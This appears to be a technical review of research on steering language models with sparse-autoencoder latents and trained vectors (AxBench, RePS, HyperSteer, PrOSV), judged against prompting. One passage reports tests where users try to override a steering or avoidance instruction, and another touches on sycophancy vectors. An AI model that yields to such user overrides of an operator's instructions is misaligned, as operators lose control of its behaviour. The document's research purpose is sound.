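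In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. Both descriptions passed the researchers' tests for 215 latents in Gemma-2-2B. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of these latents. For 64%, the concepts differed but were clearly connected, as with a latent that activates on tourism and promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The researchers could not establish a connection for the remaining 7%, which include a latent that activates on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

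The 29% understates how many latents could steer toward their label, since a judge would probably accept an answer full of holiday destinations as being about tourism. But steering with the "progress" latent does not produce text about progress.

### The filtered result on AxBench

Arad and colleagues first tested their filter by counting how often tokens from L appeared in steered text. Steering with latents that had higher output scores produced these tokens much more often, but this is close to circular, since the output score already measures whether amplification promotes them. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks for the concept named in the label.

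They ran this test on Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts each. If the output score of a concept's latent was below a threshold, they dropped the concept and averaged over the rest:

| Concepts included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
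| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The claimed two- to threefold improvement is measured from the first row to the last. Part of that increase does not come from the filter, because Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run already scored higher than AxBench. Compared with that run, the filter multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered run already accounts for three quarters of the total increase.

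They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini. They also matched the instructions to the genre of the concept, so a math concept had to appear in the answer to a math problem, where it fits more easily than in AxBench's general requests. Finally, they passed the whole activation through the SAE, which discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas AxBench adds the decoder vector to the original activation.

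The order of averaging also affects the score. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is fluent and about the concept but ignores the request (2, 0, 2 for concept, instruction and fluency), while another is fluent and helpful but leaves out the concept (0, 2, 2). AxBench gives both 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's order, and it can hide the failures on individual ratings that the harmonic mean was meant to penalize.

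The last row of the table also covers fewer concepts. Arad and colleagues don't state how many they kept, but their averages set an upper limit. If s is the share of concepts kept at layer 20, then

0.293 = s × 0.546 + (1 − s) × (average of the dropped concepts).

The dropped concepts can't average less than 0, so the filter kept at most 0.293 / 0.546, or about 54%, of the concepts at layer 20 and removed at least 46%. The same calculation for layer 31 shows that it kept at most 82%. Both limits assume that the filtered and unfiltered averages use the same answers.

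The main objection to the result is that the filter raises the average by leaving out concepts whose latents work poorly, without finding a better latent for any concept. Someone who needs all 500 concepts still gets a score of 0.293. The filter is useful to someone who can choose among concepts, or who wants a warning that a latent is unlikely to work.

Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard lists the filtered SAE's scores, 0.546 and 0.470, next to those of methods that were tested on all 500 concepts. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the same two layers, so the filtered SAE is behind at layer 20 and ahead at the other layer. Arad and colleagues report that their layer 20 score is 90.7% of the best method's, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, it is 87%. Arad and colleagues did not rerun the other methods on only the concepts that passed the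 filter. Those concepts may be easier for every method, since a concept that one token can express is easy to insert into an answer.

Liu and colleagues retested the filter on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same steered answers for every filter. They kept progressively fewer concepts and plotted the average score against the share that remained. The area under this curve was 23.2% larger for their own filter, in which a language model judges the two descriptions of each latent, than for no filter, and 30.5% larger than for the output score. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

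Liu and colleagues had an interest in a weak result for the rival method. The area also averages over both mild and strict filters, so the output score might still pick out the best few latents. But the result suggests that the filter's benefit depends on the model and layer. Even Liu and colleagues' own filter raised the score only from 0.14 to about 0.17 on average.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

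Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test whether more interpretable ones also steer better (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*). They used three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents.

For interpretability they used SAEBench's automated score, and for steering they used AxBench's procedure on 100 latents from each SAE, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. This takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

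τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs).

Over the 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or slightly negative among those with more than 500 active latents, though each of these groups has only 15 SAEs.

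Even this modest correlation may partly reflect the quality of the labels. Wang and colleagues used the same descriptions for both scores, and a vague description makes it harder to predict when a latent is active and harder for the judge to recognise the concept in steered text. Some are very vague, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". Chanin's shuffled-decoder experiment shows that the interpretability score does not depend on the decoder vector, so it can predict steering only indirectly.

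Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose latents within each SAE. Their measure, Δ Token Confidence, is the change in how sure the model is of its next word. With p₁ as the probability of the likeliest next token, they compute

ΔC = −log p₁(latent amplified) + log p₁(unchanged)

after the prompt "From my experience,", and prefer latents with a large ΔC in either direction. If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. Unlike the output score, ΔC makes no reference to any particular tokens. It measures whether the latent does anything at all, and a latent that makes the model repeat a meaningless token could also score high.

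| Latents included | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

In this comparison, the output score does improve results, by 70% to 80% on each model. Wang and colleagues report that their own measure improves on it by another 52.5% on average, but the scores in the table give gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of 30%. The 52.5% may be an average over separate SAEs, some of which would have started from very low scores.

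All these gains are probably smaller than they look. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several candidate sets, some with only a few latents, steered with each set and kept the one that scored best. They don't mention testing the winning set on new answers, so luck may have raised its score. When about one answer in ten succeeds, single scores vary by about 0.4 around their average, so the average for a set of two latents with five answers each is uncertain by roughly 0.13. The best of nine such sets would beat the true average by nearly 0.2, even with randomly chosen latents. The real sets overlap and some are larger, which reduces the effect, but luck could still explain a good part of the rise from 0.133 to 0.328.

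The paper claims that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once latents are selected, citing a τ of −0.069 with a confidence interval that includes zero. But this is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, whereas the earlier 0.298 was the correlation between interpretability and the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% against 200% for the other, so a correlation with percentage gains would count this pair as disagreement. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but not that interpretability is irrelevant among latents that steer well.

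### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well as how features are selected. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own questions with terms like "baseball" and "mlb". The task is to find latents whose activity matches a tag.

For each post they compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active, and predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold t. They score the match between a latent and a tag with a calibrated F1:

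F1c = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)).

TP is the number of posts that the latent flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly and FN the number it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a share that the researchers choose to make scores for rare and common tags comparable. They try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the highest F1c.

Their choice of π₀ = 0.001 makes false alarms expensive. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10. The effect is clearest with invented numbers for a tag that appears on 100 posts:

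| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 10 | 40 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Strict | 40 | 1 | 60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Ordinary F1 is higher with the lenient threshold, while calibrated F1 is higher with the strict one. The procedure therefore selects for latents that are active through much of a post and almost only in posts with the right tag, even if they miss many posts with that tag.

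Jørgensen and Hansen then discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. They steer Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping these latents, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents. They tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, partly using AxBench's concept scores, so layer 17 and the other four forums are the fairer test.

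With labels from several of the forums, the SAEs scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench (0.60 at layer 20 and 0.58 at layer 31). Prompting still scored higher, and it also did better with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, probably because "baseball" makes a clearer prompt than a typical machine-written description. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with its published scores instead of training it on the new concepts.

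The SAEs scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept score alone, so their remaining deficit is mostly in fluency and relevance. When asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with an amplified "China" latent recommended the Forbidden City, which earned full marks for the concept and 0 for the instruction. An "alcohol" latent did better, as the model correctly answered how to say "good evening" in French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

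The judge may also have lowered the SAEs' scores somewhat. It gave a concept score of 0 to an answer with comments in Spanish when the concept was "spain", and to one that mentioned horses when the concept was "cavalry". In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the trial showed no clear bias for or against any method.

### Does the output score explain the improvement?

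Removing the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure for choosing latents made only a modest difference to steering. The effect should have been large if latents steer badly because researchers choose them by what they detect. Latents that they chose purely for matching a tag steered well, which surprised them.

They also restored the chosen latents' old Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random latents under Neuronpedia labels. The chosen latents still steered better, even without the output score, so the improvement doesn't come only from simple tags being easier for the judge to recognise.

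This seems to contradict SAE-A, where choosing latents by detection gained nothing. The likely reason is that SAE-A had to find a latent for every concept on AxBench's list, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of latents and tags and kept the best 50, so they could skip tags the SAE represents poorly. SAE-A also used a latent's highest activation in a text, which can favor latents that detect a single word, whereas a latent that is active throughout a post is more likely to represent its topic. No experiment separates these two explanations.

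*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several tasks and steering methods and found that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour was not the best way to steer toward it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared such statistical scores with the measured effect of small pushes on the output. For the directions with the largest scores, the typical score was 130 to 400 times larger than the effect, and the effect had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the setting, where 50% is no better than chance.

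The push a latent needs may also depend on its neighbours in the dictionary. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a smaller push changes behaviour when the latent's decoder vector lies close to many others that promote the same behaviour, because steering along one also steers partly along the rest. The closeness of the vectors can be computed from the SAE's weights before any steering.

Sparsity, however, appears to matter little for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen got similar steering scores from SAEs with about ten active latents per token and from less sparse versions. This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability predicts steering performance most strongly among sparse SAEs, although Jørgensen and Hansen present the two as a contrast. Wang and colleagues' finding does not imply that sparse SAEs steer best.

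### How much of the SAE deficit came from labels and selection

Jørgensen and Hansen also blame AxBench's procedure. They write that it used one steering strength for all latents, whereas they chose a strength for each. But Wu and colleagues write in their paper that they selected the best factor "independently for every concept". The instructions that come with their code don't specify whether the choice is made per concept, but the paper's explicit account is better evidence, so this criticism is probably mistaken.

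Jørgensen and Hansen's baseline also counts against the idea that a shared strength caused AxBench's low scores. They tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia labels, choosing a strength for each, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. If a shared strength had been the cause, their scores should have been clearly higher. The baseline also suggests that clamping wasn't the problem in AxBench, although clamped latents did worse than added ones there. The main remaining differences between Jørgensen and Hansen's low scores and their high ones are the labels and the choice of latents.

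For Gemma-2-9B, the original averages over the two layers were 0.17 for SAEs, 0.59 for LoRA and 1.07 for prompting. Reaching LoRA's score closes a little under half of the gap between SAEs and prompting (about 0.42 of 0.91). The true share is smaller, because the new labels improved prompting too. Arad and colleagues' filter raised the score over their own unfiltered run by 0.25 at layer 20 and 0.08 at layer 31, but they used a more generous scale and fewer concepts.

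These figures apply to concepts that the researchers chose because the SAE had a suitable latent. They support the view that AxBench understated what the best latents can do, partly because of poor labels, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. They don't show that an SAE can steer toward a concept named in advance. A fair test would fix the list of concepts, search the whole dictionary for the latent with the best effect on each, and count a concept with no good latent as a failure. SAE-A is the closest existing experiment, but it chose latents by how well they detected the concept. The positive results also come mainly from Gemma models. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

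## Directions trained to steer, compared with prompting

Choosing a latent from a dictionary limits steering to the directions the dictionary contains. The alternative is to train a direction until the model's answers contain the concept. The one such method in AxBench, the supervised steering vector (SSV), came last with an average steering score of 0.026. Three later methods built on the same idea, RePS and HyperSteer from 2025 and PrOSV from 2026, come much closer to the performance of prompting. HyperSteer roughly matches prompting, but only on concepts from its training data.

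### RePS: learning from pairs of answers

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which shares several authors with AxBench, introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS). RePS learns one vector per concept from 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one contains the concept. For example, when the instruction is to explain fixed assets in finance and the concept is biochemical compounds, one answer compares fixed assets to protein structures and the other gives a textbook definition.

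Half of the training objective adds αw to the hidden states and compares how likely the two answers have become:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · (1/|y_c|) log P₊(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log P₊(y | x).

P₊ is the probability with αw added, and |y| is the number of tokens in y, so both terms are averages per token. The weight

β⁺ = max(log P(y | x) − log P(y_c | x), 1)

uses the unsteered model's probabilities. It is large when that model would almost never have written y_c.

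The other half trains the opposite behaviour. It removes any part of h that points along w,

h → h − (ReLU(w · h) / ‖w‖²) w,

and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer:

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · (1/|y|) log P₋(y | x) − (1/|y_c|) log P₋(y_c | x).

P₋ is the probability after the removal, and β⁻ is β⁺ with the two answers exchanged, which usually makes it 1. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

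An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures each answer's probability relative to its probability under the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its original behaviour. RePS drops that reference because the unsteered model would hardly ever give the answers that steering is meant to produce, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

RePS also varies the steering strength during training, drawing α at random from the even numbers from 2 to 20, whereas SSV always trained with α = 1. The learned vectors have a length of about 20 to 30, and the researchers chose these values of α so that αw would be roughly as long as a typical hidden state.

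RePS averages 0.720 over the four AxBench sites (combinations of model and layer). A vector trained with the same sampled factors but a plain language-modelling objective averages 0.650, and BiPO averages 0.192. BiPO was trained with a single factor, so its lower score may not be due to its objective alone. On the newer Gemma-3 models, RePS leads the language-modelling vector by only 0.011 at 12 billion parameters and 0.041 at 27 billion. Repeated runs on a small development set differed by up to 0.05, so these two leads could be noise.

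The formulas may explain why the two objectives end up so close. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model's average log-probability per token is −0.5 for y and −3 for y_c. Then β⁺ is 300 − 50 = 250, and Δ⁺ is about −750 before steering has any effect. At that value, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost equal to −Δ⁺, so training puts 250 times as much weight on making y_c more likely as on making y less likely. If the code follows the formulas literally, this half of RePS is almost the same as ordinary language modelling. The researchers did find that the two objectives give vectors with high cosine similarity.

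The vectors still fail in different ways when α is too large. For a concept about enjoyable experiences, the language-modelling vector produced scattered words and commas, while the RePS vector produced gushing but recognisable phrases about joy and sunshine.

### Suppressing a concept

A vector that adds a concept might also remove it if α is negative. The RePS paper tests this by rewriting the test requests to encourage the concept and replacing the concept score c with 2 − c, so that a high-scoring answer is relevant, fluent and free of the concept. The prompting baseline tells the model to avoid the concept.

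| Method | Gemma-2, average of four sites | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vector, language modelling | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Prompting wins on every model. RePS trains explicitly for removal, but this brings no benefit on Gemma-2 and a moderate one on Gemma-3.

Prompting falls behind the RePS vector when a user tries to override the instruction. The test covered 20 simple features of form that the model had to avoid, such as emojis or answers in Spanish. On Gemma-3-27B, an instruction placed before the user's request scored 0.77 without an override attempt and 0.28 with one. The RePS vector scored 0.96 and 0.73. The instruction's score under override attempts falls steadily as the models get larger, probably because a model that follows instructions better also follows the user's attempt to cancel them.

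The vector was already ahead on these features before the user interfered, so its robustness explains only part of the final gap. It worked well on emojis, exclamation marks and languages but poorly on past tense and the passive voice.

### HyperSteer: a vector from a description

RePS needs example answers and a separate training run for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces parameters for another model. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" and outputs a steering vector, which the steered model adds to its hidden states at layer 20.

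The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model, usually with some later layers removed. Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights so that the vectors it produces make AxBench's example answers more likely. This training uses up to about 16,000 concepts and leaves the steered model unchanged. Sun and colleagues tested three versions with different inputs. The first takes only the concept description, the second also takes the text of the user's request, and the third takes the steered model's hidden states as that model processes the request.

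| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, seen concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with request text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with hidden states | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

"Seen" concepts were in the hypernetwork's training data, though the test requests were not. On these, the strongest version beats prompting by 0.011 and 0.016 on the two models. Prompting's own scores on seen and new concepts differ by 0.031 and 0.016, so these leads amount to a tie. On new concepts, HyperSteer reaches 80% of prompting's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger. New concepts are the better test because HyperSteer is meant to steer from a description alone. The result is still strong,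 since the other steering vectors can't be tested on a new concept without examples of it.

The version of HyperSteer that receives only the concept description gives each concept one fixed vector, as RePS does, and scores lower than RePS at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (0.751 against 0.892). HyperSteer therefore matches prompting only when it adapts the vector to the request. Sun and colleagues report that the vectors for one concept remain similar across requests. Fairly small adjustments may therefore make a large difference.

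In a test on ten concepts with Gemma-2-2B, a hypernetwork that started with copied weights scored 0.733 on concepts seen in training, compared with 0.601 for one that started with random weights. HyperSteer thus relies partly on the model's existing ability to read a written description, as prompting does. Its scores on new concepts rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as many concepts.

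### PrOSV: steering only the prompt

AxBench's standard operation adds αw at every token, including those of the answer. The prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* introduced in May 2026, changes only a few tokens of the user's prompt. Its preferred form adds αw at the first two and the last two. The change still affects the answer because attention blocks in later layers use the prompt's tokens as the model generates it.

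PrOSV learns the steering factor α together with w, so nobody has to search for it afterwards. The two have to learn at compatible speeds, so the researchers used an analysis of very wide networks to choose the settings. They set learning rates whose product doesn't depend on n, the number of entries in w, and started α at a multiple of √n. They still had to tune these settings, but only once per layer, not for every concept.

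Steering more tokens can raise the concept score but lower the overall score. In a test on ten concepts with Gemma-2-9B, steering the whole prompt gave a concept score of 1.41 and an overall score of 0.71. Steering four tokens gave a concept score of 1.14 and an overall score of 0.92.

Trained with a preference objective, PrOSV scores higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 at layer 10, against 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 at layer 20, against 1.075). The Qwen test covered only 100 concepts, so the 0.042 lead there could be due to chance.

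The same work measured what steering does to a model's other abilities, which AxBench does not. These are accuracies on a short version of the GSM8K word problems while the model is also bringing in a concept:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| PrOSV | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Vector at every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |

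Steering vectors applied at every token almost eliminate the models' ability to do arithmetic, though they have some of the best scores in AxBench. AxBench's judge doesn't penalise this loss because it rates relevance, not correctness.

PrOSV does much less damage but also steers less reliably when the prompt is long. On the GSM8K prompts, which average about 1,000 tokens, PrOSV's steering score for Gemma-2-9B is 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the vector applied at every token and 1.33 for prompting. For Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV scores 1.08, which is higher than the vector applied at every token (0.90) but well below prompting (1.47).

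### The scores site by site

Stanford NLP's leaderboard, as of April 2026, puts HyperSteer first with an average of 0.917, prompting second with 0.894 and RePS third with 0.720. But HyperSteer's average covers only two sites, and the others cover four:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
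| HyperSteer, seen concepts | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |
| PrOSV, preference objective | 0.803 | – | 0.905 | – |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

On HyperSteer's two sites, prompting averages 0.903 and RePS 0.749, so HyperSteer's lead over prompting shrinks from 0.023 to 0.014. PrOSV, which is not on the leaderboard, averages 0.854 on its two Gemma sites, where prompting averages 0.887 and RePS 0.824. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* calls its results state of the art, but its comparison omits HyperSteer, which scores far higher at the one site they share. The claim is fair for methods that use one fixed vector per concept.

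The newest leaderboard entry, SAELogits, has a score only for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, where its 0.351 is below ReFT-r1 and the filtered SAE.

RePS scores 0.17 below prompting on average, about half of ReFT-r1's gap of 0.35. RePS's gap varies by model and layer. RePS and PrOSV both beat prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, but at layer 31 of the larger one, RePS reaches only 58% of prompting's score.

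The Gemma-3 results don't support the suggestion in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that prompting stops improving at about the level of Gemma-2-9B while vectors continue to benefit from stronger models. From the 12B to the 27B model, the score for prompting rises from 1.486 to 1.547 and the score for RePS from 1.230 to 1.269. Those tests allowed longer answers, so the scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table, but the ratio of RePS to prompting is. It is 83% on Gemma-3-12B and 82% on Gemma-3-27B, almost the same as the 83% at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

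### From 0.026 to 0.650 with the same kind of vector

The language-modelling vector in the table is essentially SSV trained differently. Both methods add one vector at one layer and use the same sort of loss, but the language-modelling vector's average is 25 times SSV's.

At least three things changed. Training samples steering factors from 2 to 20 instead of fixing α at 1. In the test, the factor multiplies w directly, whereas AxBench also multiplies by the highest activation. The researchers chose training settings by steering score rather than by detection score, as AxBench had. No experiment separates the effects of all three changes, but sampling the factors clearly helped, since scores varied much more from one training setting to another without it.

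With PrOSV's joint training, ordinary vectors that act at every token and keep their learned α in the test scored 0.736 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.821 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, as mentioned earlier. With α fixed at 1, the scores were 0.072 and 0.024. Sampling and joint training both make the strengths used in training match those used in the test, so their results support the suspicion that SSV failed because those strengths didn't match, not because training on the output is a bad way to find a direction.

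Most of the progress since SSV came from the new recipe, which added 0.62 to the average score. Switching from language modelling to RePS's preference objective added another 0.07. With the new recipe, SSV would have ranked above every other single direction in AxBench's original results, including ReFT-r1.

If SSV's steering score is replaced by 0.650 and its detection score stays the same, the rank correlation between detection and steering across nine methods falls from 0.33 to 0.22. A retrained vector might have a different detection score, however.

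Other methods may also be able to perform better than they have so far. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer toward became steerable after a slight change in which tokens and layers the concept vector was taken from. A low benchmark score can therefore reflect a poor method or just a poor implementation of it. A high score is more informative because it shows that the method can perform that well on the benchmark.

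### Do these vectors still detect their concepts?

There is little evidence on how well directions trained to steer detect concepts. Stanford NLP's detection leaderboard has no entries for RePS, HyperSteer or PrOSV, and there appear to be no published AUROC values for HyperSteer or PrOSV.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* plots detection curves for RePS but does not state AUROC values in the text. Vectors trained with the language-modelling objective detect concepts better than RePS vectors but steer less well. The researchers attribute the better detection to language modelling favouring directions close to the meanings of individual words, which are easier to find in a text. The two kinds of vector point in similar directions, so a small change of direction seems enough to improve one ability at the expense of the other.

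PrOSV and the full version of HyperSteer are harder to use as detectors. PrOSV's vector only has to work at the start and end of a prompt, so it isn't trained to align with hidden states where the text mentions the concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also reports that the best directions for prompt-only steering differ from those for steering every token. HyperSteer's vector depends on the request, so using it as a detector would first require choosing a request. As steering methods have improved, they have moved away from AxBench's original idea of using one vector to both detect and steer a concept.

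### Does a good steering vector contain the concept's features?

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether a steering vector encodes its intended concept. If a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge encodes that concept, an SAE should break it down into latents that include the one for the bridge. Shukla's protocol, Structural Specificity Testing, uses null baselines to check whether this happens more often than chance.

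The tests covered 950 concepts from AxBench and the security benchmark CryptoBench, four steering methods, and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right latent was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed from a formula instead of trained aligned with some latents, mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Gradient-trained vectors changed the model's behaviour most and were nearly orthogonal to the latents for their concepts.

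The vectors seem to lack the labelled latents, since the sample was probably large enough to detect even a weak link. If the dictionary has about 16,000 latents, a random choice of 20 would include the right one about once in 950 concepts. Six hits, or 0.6%, would then have been significant even after correcting for 20 tests.

Near-orthogonality to the labelled latent doesn't mean that a trained vector lacks the concept, because the labelled latent is a poor reference. In AxBench, those latents score only about 0.16 at steering Gemma-2-2B. A vector that steers well should differ from a latent that steers badly, so we would partly expect near-orthogonality. Liu and colleagues also found that what activates a latent matches what it promotes in only 29% of cases. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen came close to LoRA's score using other latents and labels, which is further evidence that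 AxBench's pairs of labels and latents are unreliable.

The decomposition could also miss a concept. Researchers train SAEs on activations, but a steering vector is a change to an activation. SAE latents cannot be negative, so an SAE cannot directly represent a vector that works partly by reducing other features. A concept may also be spread over several latents with slightly different labels, which would count as a failure in a search for one particular latent.

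Other decompositions have been more successful. The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes single "truthful" latents extracted from sycophancy vectors. On multiple-choice exam questions, these latents were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time, while the model answered 68.8% correctly. This is evidence that some steering vectors contain meaningful latents, though it comes from different behaviours and a different model.

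*Steerable but Not Decodable* supports Shukla's general point without relying on SAE labels. It studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens decoded them into incoherent lists of tokens. In one set of ten such cases, a small neural network could decode five, but no decoder the researchers tried worked on the other five. A vector can therefore control the output even when current tools can't read anything in it.

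Shukla's results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that successful steering isn't evidence that a vector matches the SAE latent with the same name. A useful control would run the test on latents known to steer toward the concept, whatever their labels. If trained vectors were orthogonal to those latents too, there would be a much stronger case that the vectors work through something other than the concept's representation.

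Behavioural tests can also mislead. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can appear to repair a model's reasoning when it only changes how often the model gives each answer.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Prompting draws on the AxBench models' extensive training to follow written instructions, such as "include references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A vector has to achieve the same effect with a few thousand numbers derived from 72 examples. Prompting also states the concept in the same words the judge uses to score answers, whereas DiffMean and RePS have to infer it from examples. The prompting instruction may include sample answers too.

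Some details of the benchmark also help prompting. Methods that train on math problems must then produce math concepts in answers to general requests. The RePS paper removed this mismatch from its Gemma-3 training data, and prompting still scored about a fifth higher than RePS, so the mismatch can't be the main reason for prompting's lead.

Other details of AxBench put prompting at a disadvantage. AxBench limits answers to 128 tokens, but the RePS paper reports that prompting usually scores higher with a longer limit, and it allows 768 tokens on Gemma-3 for that reason. For most of the vector methods, AxBench also tries 14 steering factors per concept and picks the best using the same judge that later scores the results, while prompting has no factor to tune.

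Whether prompting is a fair baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants answers that mention the bridge has no reason to discount prompting because the model was trained to follow instructions, and should also count in its favor that it harms arithmetic less. Someone who wants to know whether a direction represents the bridge learns little from the comparison, since a model can follow the instruction perfectly whether or not a researcher has found the right direction. For that purpose, random directions of the same length would be a better baseline. It would also be better to run the comparison on a model without instruction tuning, where prompting would lose most of its advantage.

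Prompting is also a weaker baseline when the user is trying to undo the steering. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, prompting was the least robust method when the request told the model to leave the concept out. Vectors applied at every token were the most robust, but they also damaged arithmetic the most. An operator could accept worse arithmetic to suppress something dangerous, but hardly to control an assistant's style. The operator would also need access to the model's activations, which prompting doesn't require, as Sun and colleagues point out.

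## Experiments on hallucination and on predicting which concepts can be steered

AxBench and SAEBench report averages over many concepts, which don't show whether the concepts easiest to detect are also the easiest to steer toward. Studies of particular behaviours seem to conflict on this question. In one study, a direction that detected hallucination perfectly made it worse when used for steering. But studies across dozens of behaviours mostly find that steering works better when a model's activations separate the examples of a behaviour more clearly.

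### Questions about things that don't exist

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Norlandia doesn't exist, so a good answer refuses to name a capital. Gemma-2-2B makes one up about 70% of the time.

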